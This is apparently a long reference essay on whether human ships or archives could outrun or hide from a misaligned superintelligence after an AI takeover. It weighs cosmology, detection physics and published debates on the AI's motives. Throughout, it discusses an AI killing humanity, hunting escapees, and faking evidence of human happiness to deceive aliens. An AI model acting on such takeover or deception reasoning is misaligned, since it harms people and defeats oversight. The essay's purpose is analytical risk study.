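Kwan, Lewis and James (2009), in *The Adventures of the Rocketeer*, conclude that a burst of acceleration followed by coasting is "of little use" between galaxies. But a rocket that kept accelerating at 1 g, the strength of gravity on Earth's surface, would cover 99% of the distance to the horizon in about 27 years of its passengers' time, compared with Heyl's earlier estimate of about 50 years. On Heyl's equations, the rocket would end up only about one light-year behind a beam of light, so even a two-year head start would keep it out of a pursuer's reach.

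The difficulty is fuel, because the engine must keep firing even after the rocket stops gaining speed. Heyl calculates that this happens after about 23 years on board, when the drag from expansion cancels the engine's push. Reaching the 30-year shell this way would take a little over 40 years of ship time. Even with pure light as its exhaust, which is the most efficient possible, the rocket would have to start with about 10¹⁹ times its final mass (this reference's calculation). A one-kilogram seed would need a starting mass equal to that of a small moon. Heyl's equations also leave out the effect of gas in the rocket's path.

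Ord mentions that a seed could also keep up its speed by breaking the journey into many shorter trips and accelerating again at the start of each. A seed that held a constant speed would need a Lorentz factor of only about 17,000 to reach the 30-year shell. But it would have to find fuel and build a launcher at every stop, with a 30-year head start on the AI.

### Sending only a signal

A light signal, which nothing can overtake, travels at the required speed and needs no fuel on the way. Ord points out that some of the light and radio waves leaving Earth today, including television broadcasts, will reach the horizon, though they may be too faint and stretched to detect.

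A signal aimed at the safe shell would have the same problem. Visible light would arrive there as radio waves with a wavelength of about 300 metres, and a message that took one second to send would take at least 18 years to receive (calculated for this reference). The signal could be permanently beyond the AI's reach, but it would save nobody unless there were a receiver in one of a handful of galaxies hundreds of billions of years from now.

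A commenter on the LessWrong post had expected nonsense but was "moderately sold" on a more modest version, beaming out detailed information about humanity. The "plan B" list suggested doing much the same with copied minds. The commenter thought the idea might suit the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, because the foundation was not focused on preventing extinction anyway.

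The signal's lead over machines travelling slower than light grows with distance, so this version could gain more time than the earlier 100-light-year example suggested. If someone in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, received the signal, machines travelling at 0.99c would arrive about 25,000 years later. That might give people rebuilt from the message enough time to move on. But Andromeda belongs to the Local Group, so they would have to leave the group to gain anything from expansion.

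The AI could also send its own message, which would arrive only T years after the first. Anyone who had rebuilt humans from a signal would already have followed complicated instructions from Earth. The AI's message could contain a harmful design or a persuasive reason to get rid of the humans.

### Borders between civilisations

A seed that became a civilisation might try to claim territory before the AI arrived. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* works out where the border falls if two civilisations expand at the same speed and each keeps whatever it reaches first. The border is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the side that started later, and it closes more tightly the longer the other side's head start.

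Applied to a seed, the same geometry gives the settlers a narrow cone pointing directly away from Earth. Suppose the seed flies L light-years at almost the speed of light, settles, and immediately begins expanding at that speed, while the AI's front leaves Earth T years after the seed did. The cone then covers a fraction T/2L of the sky. With T = 30 and L = 6 million, roughly the distance of the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, it is about a third of a degree wide and contains some 50,000 galaxies. (This is this reference's own extension of the published model.)

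The 30 years would gain the settlers fifty thousand galaxies, but only if they sent out their first ships before that time was up. They would also need self-replicating craft that could take over each galaxy before latecomers arrived, as the published model assumes. The AI would surround the cone and could attack it from the side at any point.

### Regions the AI might not want

Olson's work on communication suggests that some AIs would stop expanding by themselves. If the front moves at a fraction v of the speed of light and R is the distance to the horizon, a newly founded colony can still get a signal home only if it lies within

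R₁ = vR/(1 + v)

For a front moving close to the speed of light, this limit is about 8.3 billion light-years, and seven-eighths of the AI's final territory would lie beyond it. For a front moving at 0.26c, half of the AI's final territory would lie beyond the limit.

Bostrom argued that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would want distant resources, because it could use them to plan better and to defend its home. Olson replies that resources beyond R₁ are useless to such an AI, since neither the resources nor the results of any calculation made with them can get back. Expanding further would use up resources for no benefit. Settlers who arrived there no sooner than the AI could have would also pose no threat to it, because nothing they did could ever affect its home.

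A seed could travel slower than this AI's front and still escape, because the front would stop before reaching the seed's destination. But to get past R₁, the seed would have to average more than half the speed of light if the front is very fast, or more than a third if the front moves at 0.5c. The embryo ship is much too slow. A refuge in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, would be well inside R₁. By Olson's estimate, a colony there could exchange about 70 messages with the Milky Way before cosmic expansion cut off contact, so the AI would have many chances to interfere.

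The AI and all its distant copies would also have to keep their local goals for billions of years. Olson notes that if the machines in each galaxy found their own reasons to settle the next one, the expansion would continue past R₁. A paperclip maximiser whose goal was to make paperclips everywhere would have no reason to stop at R₁.

### If dark energy is fading

The horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If dark energy never changes, w is −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, there is still a horizon, but it is farther away for higher values of w. If w is −1/3 or higher, there is no horizon, and a pursuer with enough time could reach any galaxy.

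Recent measurements have made the standard model less certain. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reviews data from galaxies, exploding stars and the microwave background that together depart from a constant dark energy by 4.2 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 40,000 times. The final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

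In June, Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the expansion is still accelerating. But a seed's isolation would depend on how the expansion behaves over the next few hundred billion years. Schilling (2026) says in *Dark energy could be fading* that some new data hint at a remote possibility of a Big Crunch, in which the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. That would bring the galaxies beyond the horizon, and anyone who had settled there, back within reach.

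## Whether a seed could hide

A seed that can't outrun the AI might still survive if the AI never finds it. It could give itself away while people plan and pay for it, at launch, while its engine burns, during the cruise, when it brakes, and once anyone lives at the destination. (The calculations below are this reference's own unless they name a source.)

### Records on Earth

Launch records probably matter more than anything the AI could see through a telescope. An AI that took over later could not watch the launch, because the light from it passes Earth only once, but it would have the records. Governments register launches with the United Nations, tracking stations log speed and direction, and invoices show how much the craft weighed and how much propellant it carried. With those figures and the rocket equation, the AI could work out how much the craft could still change its speed.

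The superintelligence could then calculate where the craft had gone. Bailer-Jones and Farnocchia (2019), in *Future stellar flybys of the Voyager and Pioneer spacecraft*, did this for four probes, starting from public NASA tracking data. They calculated how the Milky Way's gravity would move the probes and 7.4 million stars, to find which stars each probe would pass in the next few million years. Pioneer 10, for example, will pass about three-quarters of a light-year from the star HIP 117795 in 90,000 years. They ignored the errors in the probes' paths because these were so much smaller than the errors in the stars' motions.

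They left out a fifth probe, New Horizons, because it might still change course. A seed could change course with a small burn once nobody was tracking it. A sideways push of 1 km/s would turn an embryo ship at 0.05c by only 14 arcseconds, but it would turn a craft at Voyager 1's speed by more than three degrees. A slow seed can therefore hide its direction much better, but it stays much closer to Earth.

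The builders could delete their own records, but suppliers, banks and tracking stations would still have theirs, as would anyone who had photographed the launch site from orbit. Decoys might help a little, but if a hundred launched with the real seed, the AI would have 101 paths to check, which is a small task for a superintelligence.

### Engines and launchers

The fusion embryo ship described earlier would put about 7.8 × 10²⁰ joules into its exhaust while speeding up. Over a ten-year burn, the engine's power would average 2.5 terawatts, about an eighth of what humanity uses. Even if only 1% of that leaked as heat, the ship would give off 25 gigawatts.

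*To Detect a Starship* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) summarises the engineer Robert Zubrin's 1995 estimates of how far away astronomers could detect much larger ships, of about a million tons. An antimatter engine giving off 10,000 terawatts of gamma rays a light-year away would send only 7.5 photons a year through each square metre of a detector, so Zubrin considered it undetectable. X-rays from a fusion engine would be barely detectable at that distance. But the Hubble Space Telescope could see visible light from the exhaust of a 120,000-terawatt antimatter rocket about 300 light-years away.

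A seed is unlikely to have an engine that powerful, but Zubrin was thinking of human instruments. A gamma-ray detector of one square kilometre would catch a photon from the first engine about every four seconds. A ship accelerating away from Earth also points its exhaust back towards Earth, where the AI is.

Laser launchers are conspicuous too. *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable* (Benford and Benford, 2016) suggests that stray radiation from beams that carry power or push spacecraft may be the easiest sign of an advanced civilisation to detect. *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2026) models a 1.5-terawatt laser pushing a one-tonne sail. About 5% of the light, or 80 gigawatts, would miss the sail. Anyone in line with the beam would see a flash lasting about 30 seconds, which NASA's new Roman space telescope could detect from anywhere in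 the Milky Way. The main beam is brighter still. According to *Interstellar communication. X. The colors of optical SETI* (2018), the Starshot laser, if aimed at the planet Proxima b, would look about as bright as Venus from there and be visible to the naked eye out to roughly 6,500 light-years.

Since these beams point away from Earth, they would mainly alert aliens, or any machines the AI had already sent ahead. On Earth, the AI could more simply check the laser's log of where it had pointed.

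Astronomers might also record a launch by accident. The Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the sky in June 2026, and the Roman Space Telescope launched in August, as Guillochon and Loeb note. A bright engine that burned for years in view of such surveys would probably appear in their archives, no matter what records the builders had deleted.

### The heat of a small habitat

After the engine stops, a crew still needs power for light, air and growing food, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The ship has to radiate that heat into space or the people inside will cook. A surface at room temperature radiates about 400 watts per square metre, most strongly at wavelengths near 10 micrometres, in the infrared. If a habitat gives off P watts evenly in all directions, the power reaching each square metre at distance d is

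F = P/(4πd²)

Take a habitat that uses one megawatt, enough for about a hundred people at present American levels of energy use. A light-year is 9.46 × 10¹⁵ metres, so at that distance

F = 10⁶/(4π × (9.46 × 10¹⁵)²) ≈ 9 × 10⁻²⁸ watts per square metre

A mirror of one square kilometre would collect 9 × 10⁻²² watts. A 10-micrometre photon carries 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the mirror would catch roughly one photon every 22 seconds. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) has a collecting area of 25 square metres, according to *The Mid-Infrared Instrument for the James Webb Space Telescope, IX* (2015), so it would catch one about every ten days.

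The crew could keep the side of the ship facing Earth cold and radiate the heat forwards. This would hide the ship from telescopes near the Sun, but an AI with telescopes off to the side or at the ship's destination would still see the heat.

### Finding one photon among thousands

The habitat's photons would arrive mixed with many others, mostly from warm dust in the solar system. Landgraf and Jehn calculated in *Zodiacal Infrared Foreground Prediction for Space Based Infrared Interferometer Missions* that, at 10 micrometres, this dust's glow is at least a hundred times fainter over most of the sky when seen from near Jupiter's orbit than from near Earth's.

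For a telescope that looks at the smallest patch of sky it can distinguish, in a band about five micrometres wide, the dust supplies about 7,500 photons a second near Earth and 75 near Jupiter's orbit. Only about a third of the habitat's heat falls in that band, which leaves one photon every 70 seconds. If s is the number of photons per second from the habitat and b the number from the background, the habitat stands out by five standard deviations after

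t = 25b/s²

This comes to about 30 years near Earth, but less than four months near Jupiter's orbit. The telescope would also have to be very cold, because warm mirrors glow at these wavelengths. Even JWST's mirrors, at about 40 degrees above absolute zero, add to the background it detects, according to *How dark the sky* (2022).

A bigger mirror collects more light and focuses more sharply, so each pixel covers less of the glowing dust. The patch of sky that a telescope can distinguish shrinks in proportion to the mirror's area, a relation given in *Large Interferometer For Exoplanets (LIFE)* (2022). This offsets the extra light collected from the dust, so the background in each pixel stays the same while the signal grows, and the observing time falls with the square of the area. Ten square kilometres of mirror would need a little over a day instead of four months, and a hundred would need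 16 minutes.

An AI with a large industry in space could detect the same habitat from much farther away. A single telescope with a million square kilometres of mirror, about the area of Egypt, could detect it from 1,000 light-years away in four months. A million separate one-kilometre telescopes could detect it from only about 32 light-years away, because each would add its own background noise.

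All these times assume the AI knows where to point. The one-square-kilometre telescope would divide the sky into about 10¹⁷ patches. With a million-pixel camera, it would need 130 billion exposures of four months each to search them all, and chance alone would produce tens of billions of false detections. But if the records narrowed the seed's direction to within one arcsecond, a single exposure would be enough. If an embryo ship then made a secret sideways burn of 1 km/s, the AI would need about 140 exposures to find it, or one exposure with each of 140 telescopes.

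### Fast ships and cold archives

A ship's speed affects how bright it looks. *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) describes a "headlight effect", in which a hot ship moving close to the speed of light concentrates its heat in front of it. At 0.99c, a ship would look about 40,000 times fainter from behind than it would at rest, and about 40,000 times brighter to a machine ahead of it. At 0.05c, it would look only 18% fainter from behind.

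Very fast ships would be detectable even with everything on board switched off, because they would scatter the cosmic microwave background. Yurtsever and Wilkinson calculated that as a ship went by, a distant observer would see radiation that rapidly brightened while its apparent temperature fell, which no known natural object is likely to produce. The signal is strong in their examples at 0.95c and 0.99c, but much weaker at 0.64c. They had not yet calculated how far away it could be detected. A ship at 0.05c would change the temperature of the microwaves it reflected by only about 10%, so scattering is not much of a threat to a seed.

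Gas matters more at such speeds. By the gas-impact formula Sandberg uses, a craft at 0.05c would absorb roughly 1.7 watts per square metre of its front, enough to keep a small inert archive at about 50 degrees above absolute zero. An archive at Voyager's speed would absorb almost nothing from the gas and would cool to about 3 degrees above absolute zero, nearly the temperature of the sky behind it.

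The AI might look for reflected sunlight instead, but at one light-year sunlight is about four billion times weaker than at Earth. If the archive had one square metre of reflective surface, the one-square-kilometre mirror would receive one photon from it about every 40 million years. A slow, inert archive is therefore very hard to find unless the AI has records of it or happens to pass close by.

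### Braking and settling

Braking could also give a crew away. A magnetic sail would save propellant by pushing against the charged gas between the stars, but it would make the gas emit radio waves. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) reports Zubrin's estimate that a 6-kilometre antenna in orbit could detect a million-ton fusion ship braking this way from 0.1c at a distance of 400 light-years. The signal's frequency would drop as the ship slowed, which would show that it was artificial. One reader noted that the gas streaming from the Sun would block such low frequencies near Earth, so the antenna would have to be in the outer solar system.

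Zubrin's detection distance is proportional to the square root of the ship's mass. For a 1,000-tonne embryo ship it would be about 13 light-years, three times the distance to Proxima Centauri, though probably less for a ship braking from only 0.05c.

A settlement needs more power as it grows. The table shows how far away the telescope near Jupiter's orbit could detect different seeds in four months if it were pointed at them. The distances are calculated for seeds that radiate their heat at room temperature and aren't outshone by a nearby star.

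| Seed | Heat given off | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|
| Archive with a small nuclear battery | 100 watts | 0.01 light-years |
| Embryo ship with its computers and refrigeration running | 10 kilowatts | 0.1 light-years |
| Habitat for a hundred people | 1 megawatt | 1 light-year |
| Growing settlement | 1 gigawatt | 32 light-years |
| Civilisation using as much power as humanity today | 19 terawatts | 4,400 light-years |

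A settlement close to a star would be harder to detect because the star gives off far more infrared than the settlement does, but the AI's machines will be heading for stars anyway.

Seeds sent together are also easier to see. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) notes that even slow spacecraft could produce detectable infrared if they were large, or numerous and close together. Seeds would be safer travelling apart, but they could not then share parts or people.

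The archive is the easiest seed to hide because nobody lives in it. To rebuild a civilisation, the survivors would have to use more power every decade, and each hundredfold increase would make them visible from ten times as far away. They could stay at a hundred people and one megawatt, but a group that small would probably struggle to maintain its ship.

### Comets, starless planets and empty space

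The AI has the least reason to visit empty interstellar space, and a crew could bring enough energy to live there for a long time. About four tonnes of uranium-235, completely fissioned, would supply one megawatt of heat for 10,000 years. Replacing worn-out machinery and leaked air would be much harder than supplying energy.

An archive could drift. Bailer-Jones and Farnocchia estimate that a probe like Voyager passes within 3.3 light-years of a star about every 50,000 years and would take around 10²⁰ years to hit one. If the AI put a one-square-kilometre telescope at every star, an archive giving off 100 watts would come within detection range of one about once every five billion years, and the telescope would still have to be pointing the right way.

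Comets far from the Sun have water, carbon and plenty of ice for shielding. They could also hide heat better than any spacecraft. In 10,000 years, a one-megawatt habitat at the centre of a comet 20 kilometres across would produce enough heat to melt about half a cubic kilometre of ice, out of more than 4,000. Ice conducts heat slowly, so hardly any would reach the surface in that time. After millions of years the heat would escape, but it would be spread over the whole surface, which would be only about 11 degrees above absolute zero. The AI would then have to search at much longer wavelengths, among perhaps a trillion other comets.

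The difficulty with hiding in a distant comet is reaching it. A craft at Voyager 1's speed would take about 2,800 years to travel 10,000 times the Earth-Sun distance, and would then have to brake and dig. If the AI had the launch records, it could also list the comets near the craft's path.

Planets without stars could hide a larger settlement. Earth gives off about 47 terawatts of heat from its interior. A one-gigawatt settlement deep inside a similar starless planet would add one part in 47,000 to the planet's heat output, if it spread its heat over a wide area. But astronomers know of no Earth-sized starless planet near the Sun, and an embryo ship would have no sunlight to use on arrival.

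None of these places would be safe forever from an AI that eventually used most of the available matter. In the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg says a self-replicating probe would need only an asteroid to get started. Most solid surfaces in the solar system are similar, dry gravel with some water and iron, so a machine that could mine one small body could mine many others. Forty doublings would produce enough machines to mine a trillion comets. A starless planet holds far more material than any comet, so the AI would probably get to it sooner. A small archive in empty space might last longest because it would not be worth collecting.

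An AI that left most matter untouched might still be guarding it. In the same interview, Sandberg says advanced civilisations might sleep for more than a trillion years, until the universe is colder and each unit of energy allows far more computation. They would leave caretakers awake to stop newcomers from using up the matter. A 2019 paper disputes the physics behind the claimed gain in computation. If an AI did sleep and leave caretakers, hidden humans might go unnoticed for a very long time, but only if they never used enough matter to count as a loss.

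### Hunters in the dark

Some people explain the absence of visible aliens by supposing that self-replicating machines destroy any civilisation that makes itself noticeable, so only the quiet ones survive. Sandberg and Armstrong analysed this idea using game theory in their paper *Hunters in the dark*. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris his main reasons for doubting it.

The hunters would have to destroy each civilisation before it could launch replicators of its own. Sandberg thinks a fast-moving civilisation might spread widely enough in space to be very hard to wipe out within only 100 to 200 years of its first radio signals, so the hunters would have to act within about a century. Humans have been sending radio signals for longer than that and are still here, which is some evidence that there are no hunters nearby. If several civilisations had built hunters, the hunters would also fight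 one another, and astronomers should be able to see the war. Sandberg put the chance that hunters explain why we see no alien civilisations at 1% or less.

This is mildly encouraging for a seed hiding from aliens, but it is weak evidence about hiding from an AI from Earth. Sandberg's hunters have to watch a whole galaxy for civilisations that could appear anywhere, whereas the AI would know that humans existed and might know where they had gone.

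His reasoning also suggests that settlers need to stay quiet only until they have spread too far to destroy. Suppose a settlement ten light-years from the AI's nearest telescope starts at one megawatt and doubles its power use every two years, roughly the pace Binder estimates for a fully automated economy without fossil fuels. After 13 years it would reach 100 megawatts, enough for the telescope in the earlier example to detect. The light would take ten years to reach the telescope, the observation would take four months, and a pursuer travelling at 0.5c would need another 20 years to arrive. By then the settlement would be using about 3.7 terawatts, nearly a fifth as much as humanity uses today.

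With a hundred square kilometres of mirror, the AI could detect the settlement from its first day, and the pursuer would arrive when the settlement was using only about 40 gigawatts. Either way, the settlers would need highly automated industry almost as soon as they landed. They would also need weapons. Sandberg thinks the best defence against self-replicating hunters is a widely spread swarm of self-replicating guards, but settlers could not build one while keeping their power use low enough to stay hidden.

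## Whether a misaligned AI would pursue a seed

Speed and concealment matter only if the AI wants to catch the seed. Most published arguments about an AI's motives concern people on Earth, and several of them work badly, or even in reverse, for people who have left. (The calculations below are this reference's own unless they name a source.)

### The fear of a second superintelligence

The main reason for an AI to pursue a seed is that the people on board might build a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares points out that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another. The second AI could be a match for the first, even if humans alone might not be. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them.

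A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to watch every human, and that the guards would use little energy compared with the humans themselves. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

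Both replies assume that the guards are where the humans are, but a seed would leave the guards behind. An embryo ship would also carry a capable AI from the start, as its caretaker. Even an archive could be dangerous, because the world's scientific papers include those on how to build AI. The builders could leave those papers out and use simple computers, but the AI could not check that they had done so without catching the seed.

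A growing settlement would also use matter and energy that the AI might want. At the growth rate in the earlier example, a one-megawatt settlement would match the power of the finished Dyson swarm after about 134 years. The AI would probably have many more stars by then, but the settlers would no longer be negligible.

An AI that weighs costs against benefits would pursue the seed if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the seed would otherwise do damage, L is the size of the damage and C is the cost of pursuit. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the settlers would keep a Sun-like star from the AI for a billion years. The expected loss is then 1,000 years of that star's output. Launching a 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light would take about eight microseconds of the swarm's output. Searching for the seed would add to the cost, but not enough to change the answer.

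Pursuit would look much less attractive before the AI had built a large industry in space, because an AI still fighting for control would have better uses for the energy. The AI might still pursue the seed later.

An AI that was already sending probes to every star might not send a special one after the settlers, since its other probes would reach them anyway. A dedicated pursuer would only arrive some years sooner, which would matter mainly if the settlers might build a rival AI in that time.

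### Too weak to matter

The AI might ignore a seed because it was harmless. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes forecasters who think that people in remote places could survive for this reason, at least until they started rebuilding civilisation. On this view, a seed would become less safe once it began to rebuild civilisation.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more optimistically that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because agents with conflicting goals, even of different species, have often reached arrangements that avoided catastrophe. A seed would be easy to avoid, since it is already leaving. But humans have wiped out many species that they were ignoring, often by taking over their habitat.

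The AI might also want to study humans. In a reply to *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, one commenter writes as an AI that doesn't care about people but would keep them around "in some form" while they might still be useful. An AI with billions of people on Earth would learn little more from a few hundred on a ship, unless it wanted to see how an isolated society develops.

### How much caring is enough

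If the AI cared slightly about humans, it might spare them because doing so would take so little of its resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

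Greenblatt expects the AI's industry to make Earth uninhabitable eventually, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the AI has some reason to keep people alive. But it could first move everyone into shelters. He thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Ord's figures support this, since a month's delay would put about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or one part in 80 billion of what the AI could otherwise reach.

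Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The motive could come from its own values or from other civilisations offering something in return for human survival. He thinks there is a 15–20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. An impatient AI might refuse even a short delay, and AIs racing one another might be unable to risk one. An AI might also never act on such a low priority.

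One commenter objected that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a slight share of your resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a quarter of a galaxy is a tiny share of the total, but it still contains about 25 billion stars, and an AI that preferred those stars to the humans would take them. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a tiny fraction of one's wealth, however large that wealth is. He added that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

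The objection is weaker for a seed, because the AI would lose 25 billion times less by letting settlers keep one star than by delaying for a month. An AI that valued human survival as much as a thousand stars would refuse to wait for Earth's population, but might leave the settlers alone. This is an advantage of leaving if the settlers stay at one star and the AI has no other reason to fear them. However, the same AI could also move a few hundred people from Earth to a spare asteroid without delaying its factories for long.

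Others disagree with Greenblatt's numbers. A commenter who found the basic argument reasonable put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would probably fight back as industry spreads rather than die passively.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though they do not claim to be certain. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

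*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. Its other preferences would distort any slight concern for people, and it might want to change the humans it preserved, much as a conservationist might want to rid nature of mosquitoes that kill children. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

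An AI might also chase a seed because it cares about humans in a distorted way. It might apply its own idea of what is good for humans to everyone, including those who had tried to escape. The settlers would be safer with an AI that cared about what they wanted. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* includes the argument that such concern is possible, since people care a little about what cows want even though cows are powerless. The example is only partly reassuring because people still eat cows.

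### Trading humans with aliens

Other civilisations could give the AI a reason to keep humans alive even if it did not care about them. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) considers an AI that expects to meet fast-expanding aliens one day. Having living, flourishing creators would be evidence that the AI could live peacefully with others.

How much this mattered would depend on how the AI made decisions. An AI that considered only the effects of its actions would keep humans only if it expected them to be useful. It would have a stronger reason to keep them if it believed that similar AIs elsewhere would make the same choice, because it would prefer a universe in which those AIs were peaceful too.

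Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses the AI directly. His version of the argument requires only that someone might be watching, either aliens or whoever runs the simulation that the AI might be living in, and might reward it for treating its creators well. He suggests that the AI spend a millionth of its resources on humans, which for an AI that controlled a galaxy would be the energy of 100,000 stars.

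In an informal estimate from an online discussion that illustrates the argument, the AI has a 10% chance of being in a simulation and a 10% chance of meeting aliens, with a one-in-ten chance in each case that having preserved humans makes a difference. Killing everyone would then add about two percentage points to the risk to the AI's survival, which seems a large risk to take for the atoms and the little time it would gain.

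However, the AI could keep samples instead of living people. Scanning everyone's brain might strain a young AI's resources, but freezing or chemically preserving bodies would take far less than housing billions of people in space. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored minds to aliens, but he expects most versions of this to include a step that people would call death. Greenblatt agrees that a stored mind is dead if nobody ever runs it, although he thinks running a few would use so little of the AI's resources that almost any motive would be enough. The AI might also kill everyone and fake the evidence of their happiness. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* admits that it has no good answer to this objection.

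Some people hope to strengthen the AI's motive in advance. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a broadcast asking aliens to favour AIs that have treated their creators well. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal to a future AI, concedes that the AI probably already knows its arguments and could refute them.

The prospect of trade with aliens gives the AI little reason to let a seed go, since it could trade people or samples from Earth just as well. But if the AI had hurriedly killed everyone on Earth and only later thought about aliens, the seed would be valuable because it carried the last living humans, and the AI would want to capture them unharmed. It might instead leave them free, because independent settlers would be more convincing witnesses than captives who might have been "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras", though it would then risk them building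 a rival.

Turchin also argues that an AI should hesitate to kill humans because it could never undo this, but could always change its mind if it spared them. This makes sense for people within its reach. But a seed becomes harder to catch every year, so an AI that wanted to keep its options open would capture it or send something to follow it.

### An economist's case for restraint

Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that self-interest could restrain an AI that gave no weight to human welfare. In the model, an AI needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from humans or steal it from them. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc.

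Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. Humans can move some of their production to a rival that steals less, so the AI leaves them some of the zinc to keep them from moving. In the next version, humans have nowhere to go, but the AI can still do better by taxing them than by taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.

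The calculation works as follows, with different letters from Thompson's to avoid confusion with the head start. Let G be what the AI gains in the first year by taking everything, L what it can take in each later year from people it has ruined, and M what it gains every year from a moderate tax. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It chooses the tax if

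M/(1 − δ) ≥ G + δL/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(G − L) ≥ G − M

If G is 100, M is 30 and L is 5, the AI taxes when δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan.

The last version gives the AI only one chance to steal. Humans respond by producing just enough for themselves, so there is nothing worth taking. If the AI wants more, it has to compensate them in advance; otherwise, it ignores them.

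These conditions mostly fail for a seed that has left. The AI collects no taxes from a ship light-years away, so M and L are both zero and the inequality requires δ to be at least 1, which is impossible. The AI's patience therefore does not protect the seed. It may even endanger it, because a patient AI gives more weight to the far future, when most of the damage a rival AI could do would occur.

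In Thompson's version with rival AIs, people protect themselves by being able to leave, which makes it sound more promising. But they leave for another superintelligence, and the threat works only because the first AI would want to keep their output. Losing a few hundred people would hardly affect it, and people who have already left can no longer threaten to leave.

Having too little to be worth robbing would suit a seed better, as long as the AI did not fear a rival. The settlers might also try to trade by radio, but an order and its reply would take 8.5 years to travel between Earth and Proxima Centauri. Their most valuable offer might be a promise not to build an AI of their own, but the existing AI could not easily check that they kept it. Thompson suggests that people could pay even an AI that needed nothing from them to limit the harm it did, but only if both sides could define and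 enforce the deal cheaply.

The model also has a weakness on Earth, because it assumes that the AI will go on wanting what humans produce. Economists often argue that even a much stronger party gains by trading with a weaker one, because each can specialise. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that this takes the weaker party's existence for granted. When a horse's work was worth less than its hay, its owner could send it to a glue factory. Earth needs very little of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he would not hand over just because he could afford to.

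Yudkowsky is probably right about an AI that can build workers that outperform humans. Thompson's argument applies to the years before then, when the AI might still need people to run power stations and factories, but a seed's passengers would not be among those people.

### Four kinds of AI

The effect of launching depends on why the AI is dangerous. The table compares four simplified types, although a real AI could combine them.

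| AI | The seed | People on Earth | Did launching help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent resource user | Survives in flight, but the front overruns it if it settles | Die as industry spreads | Yes, by buying time |
| Rival-averse planner | The AI hunts it | Die, or live under guard | Perhaps for a while, but it may have made things worse |
| Earth-bound | Probably survives | Depends on what the AI wants Earth for | Yes, if the AI ruins Earth |
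| Mildly caring | The AI leaves it alone or brings it back | Some survive, perhaps in shelters | Not much |

The indifferent resource user takes whatever matter it reaches, without looking for humans. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares imagines one that spreads at nearly the speed of light and rips stars apart, burning any young alien civilisations around them. Human settlers there would die too. A crew or an archive that stayed between the stars might escape, but neither would lead to a new civilisation unless the expansion stopped.

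The rival-averse planner wants to stop anyone from building a competing superintelligence. If it thinks guards are reliable, it can let people on Earth live, but it has to catch the seed, so the passengers would have been safer at home. If it prefers to kill everyone, as Soares expects, leaving might let the passengers live some years longer.

The case for launching is strongest if the AI's goals are limited to Earth. Christiano mentions an AI that might want to turn Earth into a giant data centre. Everyone on Earth could die, but a seed heading away would not be in the AI's way. For the AI to leave the seed alone, however, it must also feel secure enough on Earth to ignore the possibility that the settlers' descendants might return with their own superintelligence. An AI with a gentler goal for Earth, such as keeping the planet unchanged, might let people stay.

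A mildly caring AI would spare at least some people wherever they were. Leaving would then expose passengers to the dangers of the voyage, such as a broken pump, to escape an AI that meant them no harm. Leaving could help only if the AI cared enough to give up one star but not enough to delay its expansion.
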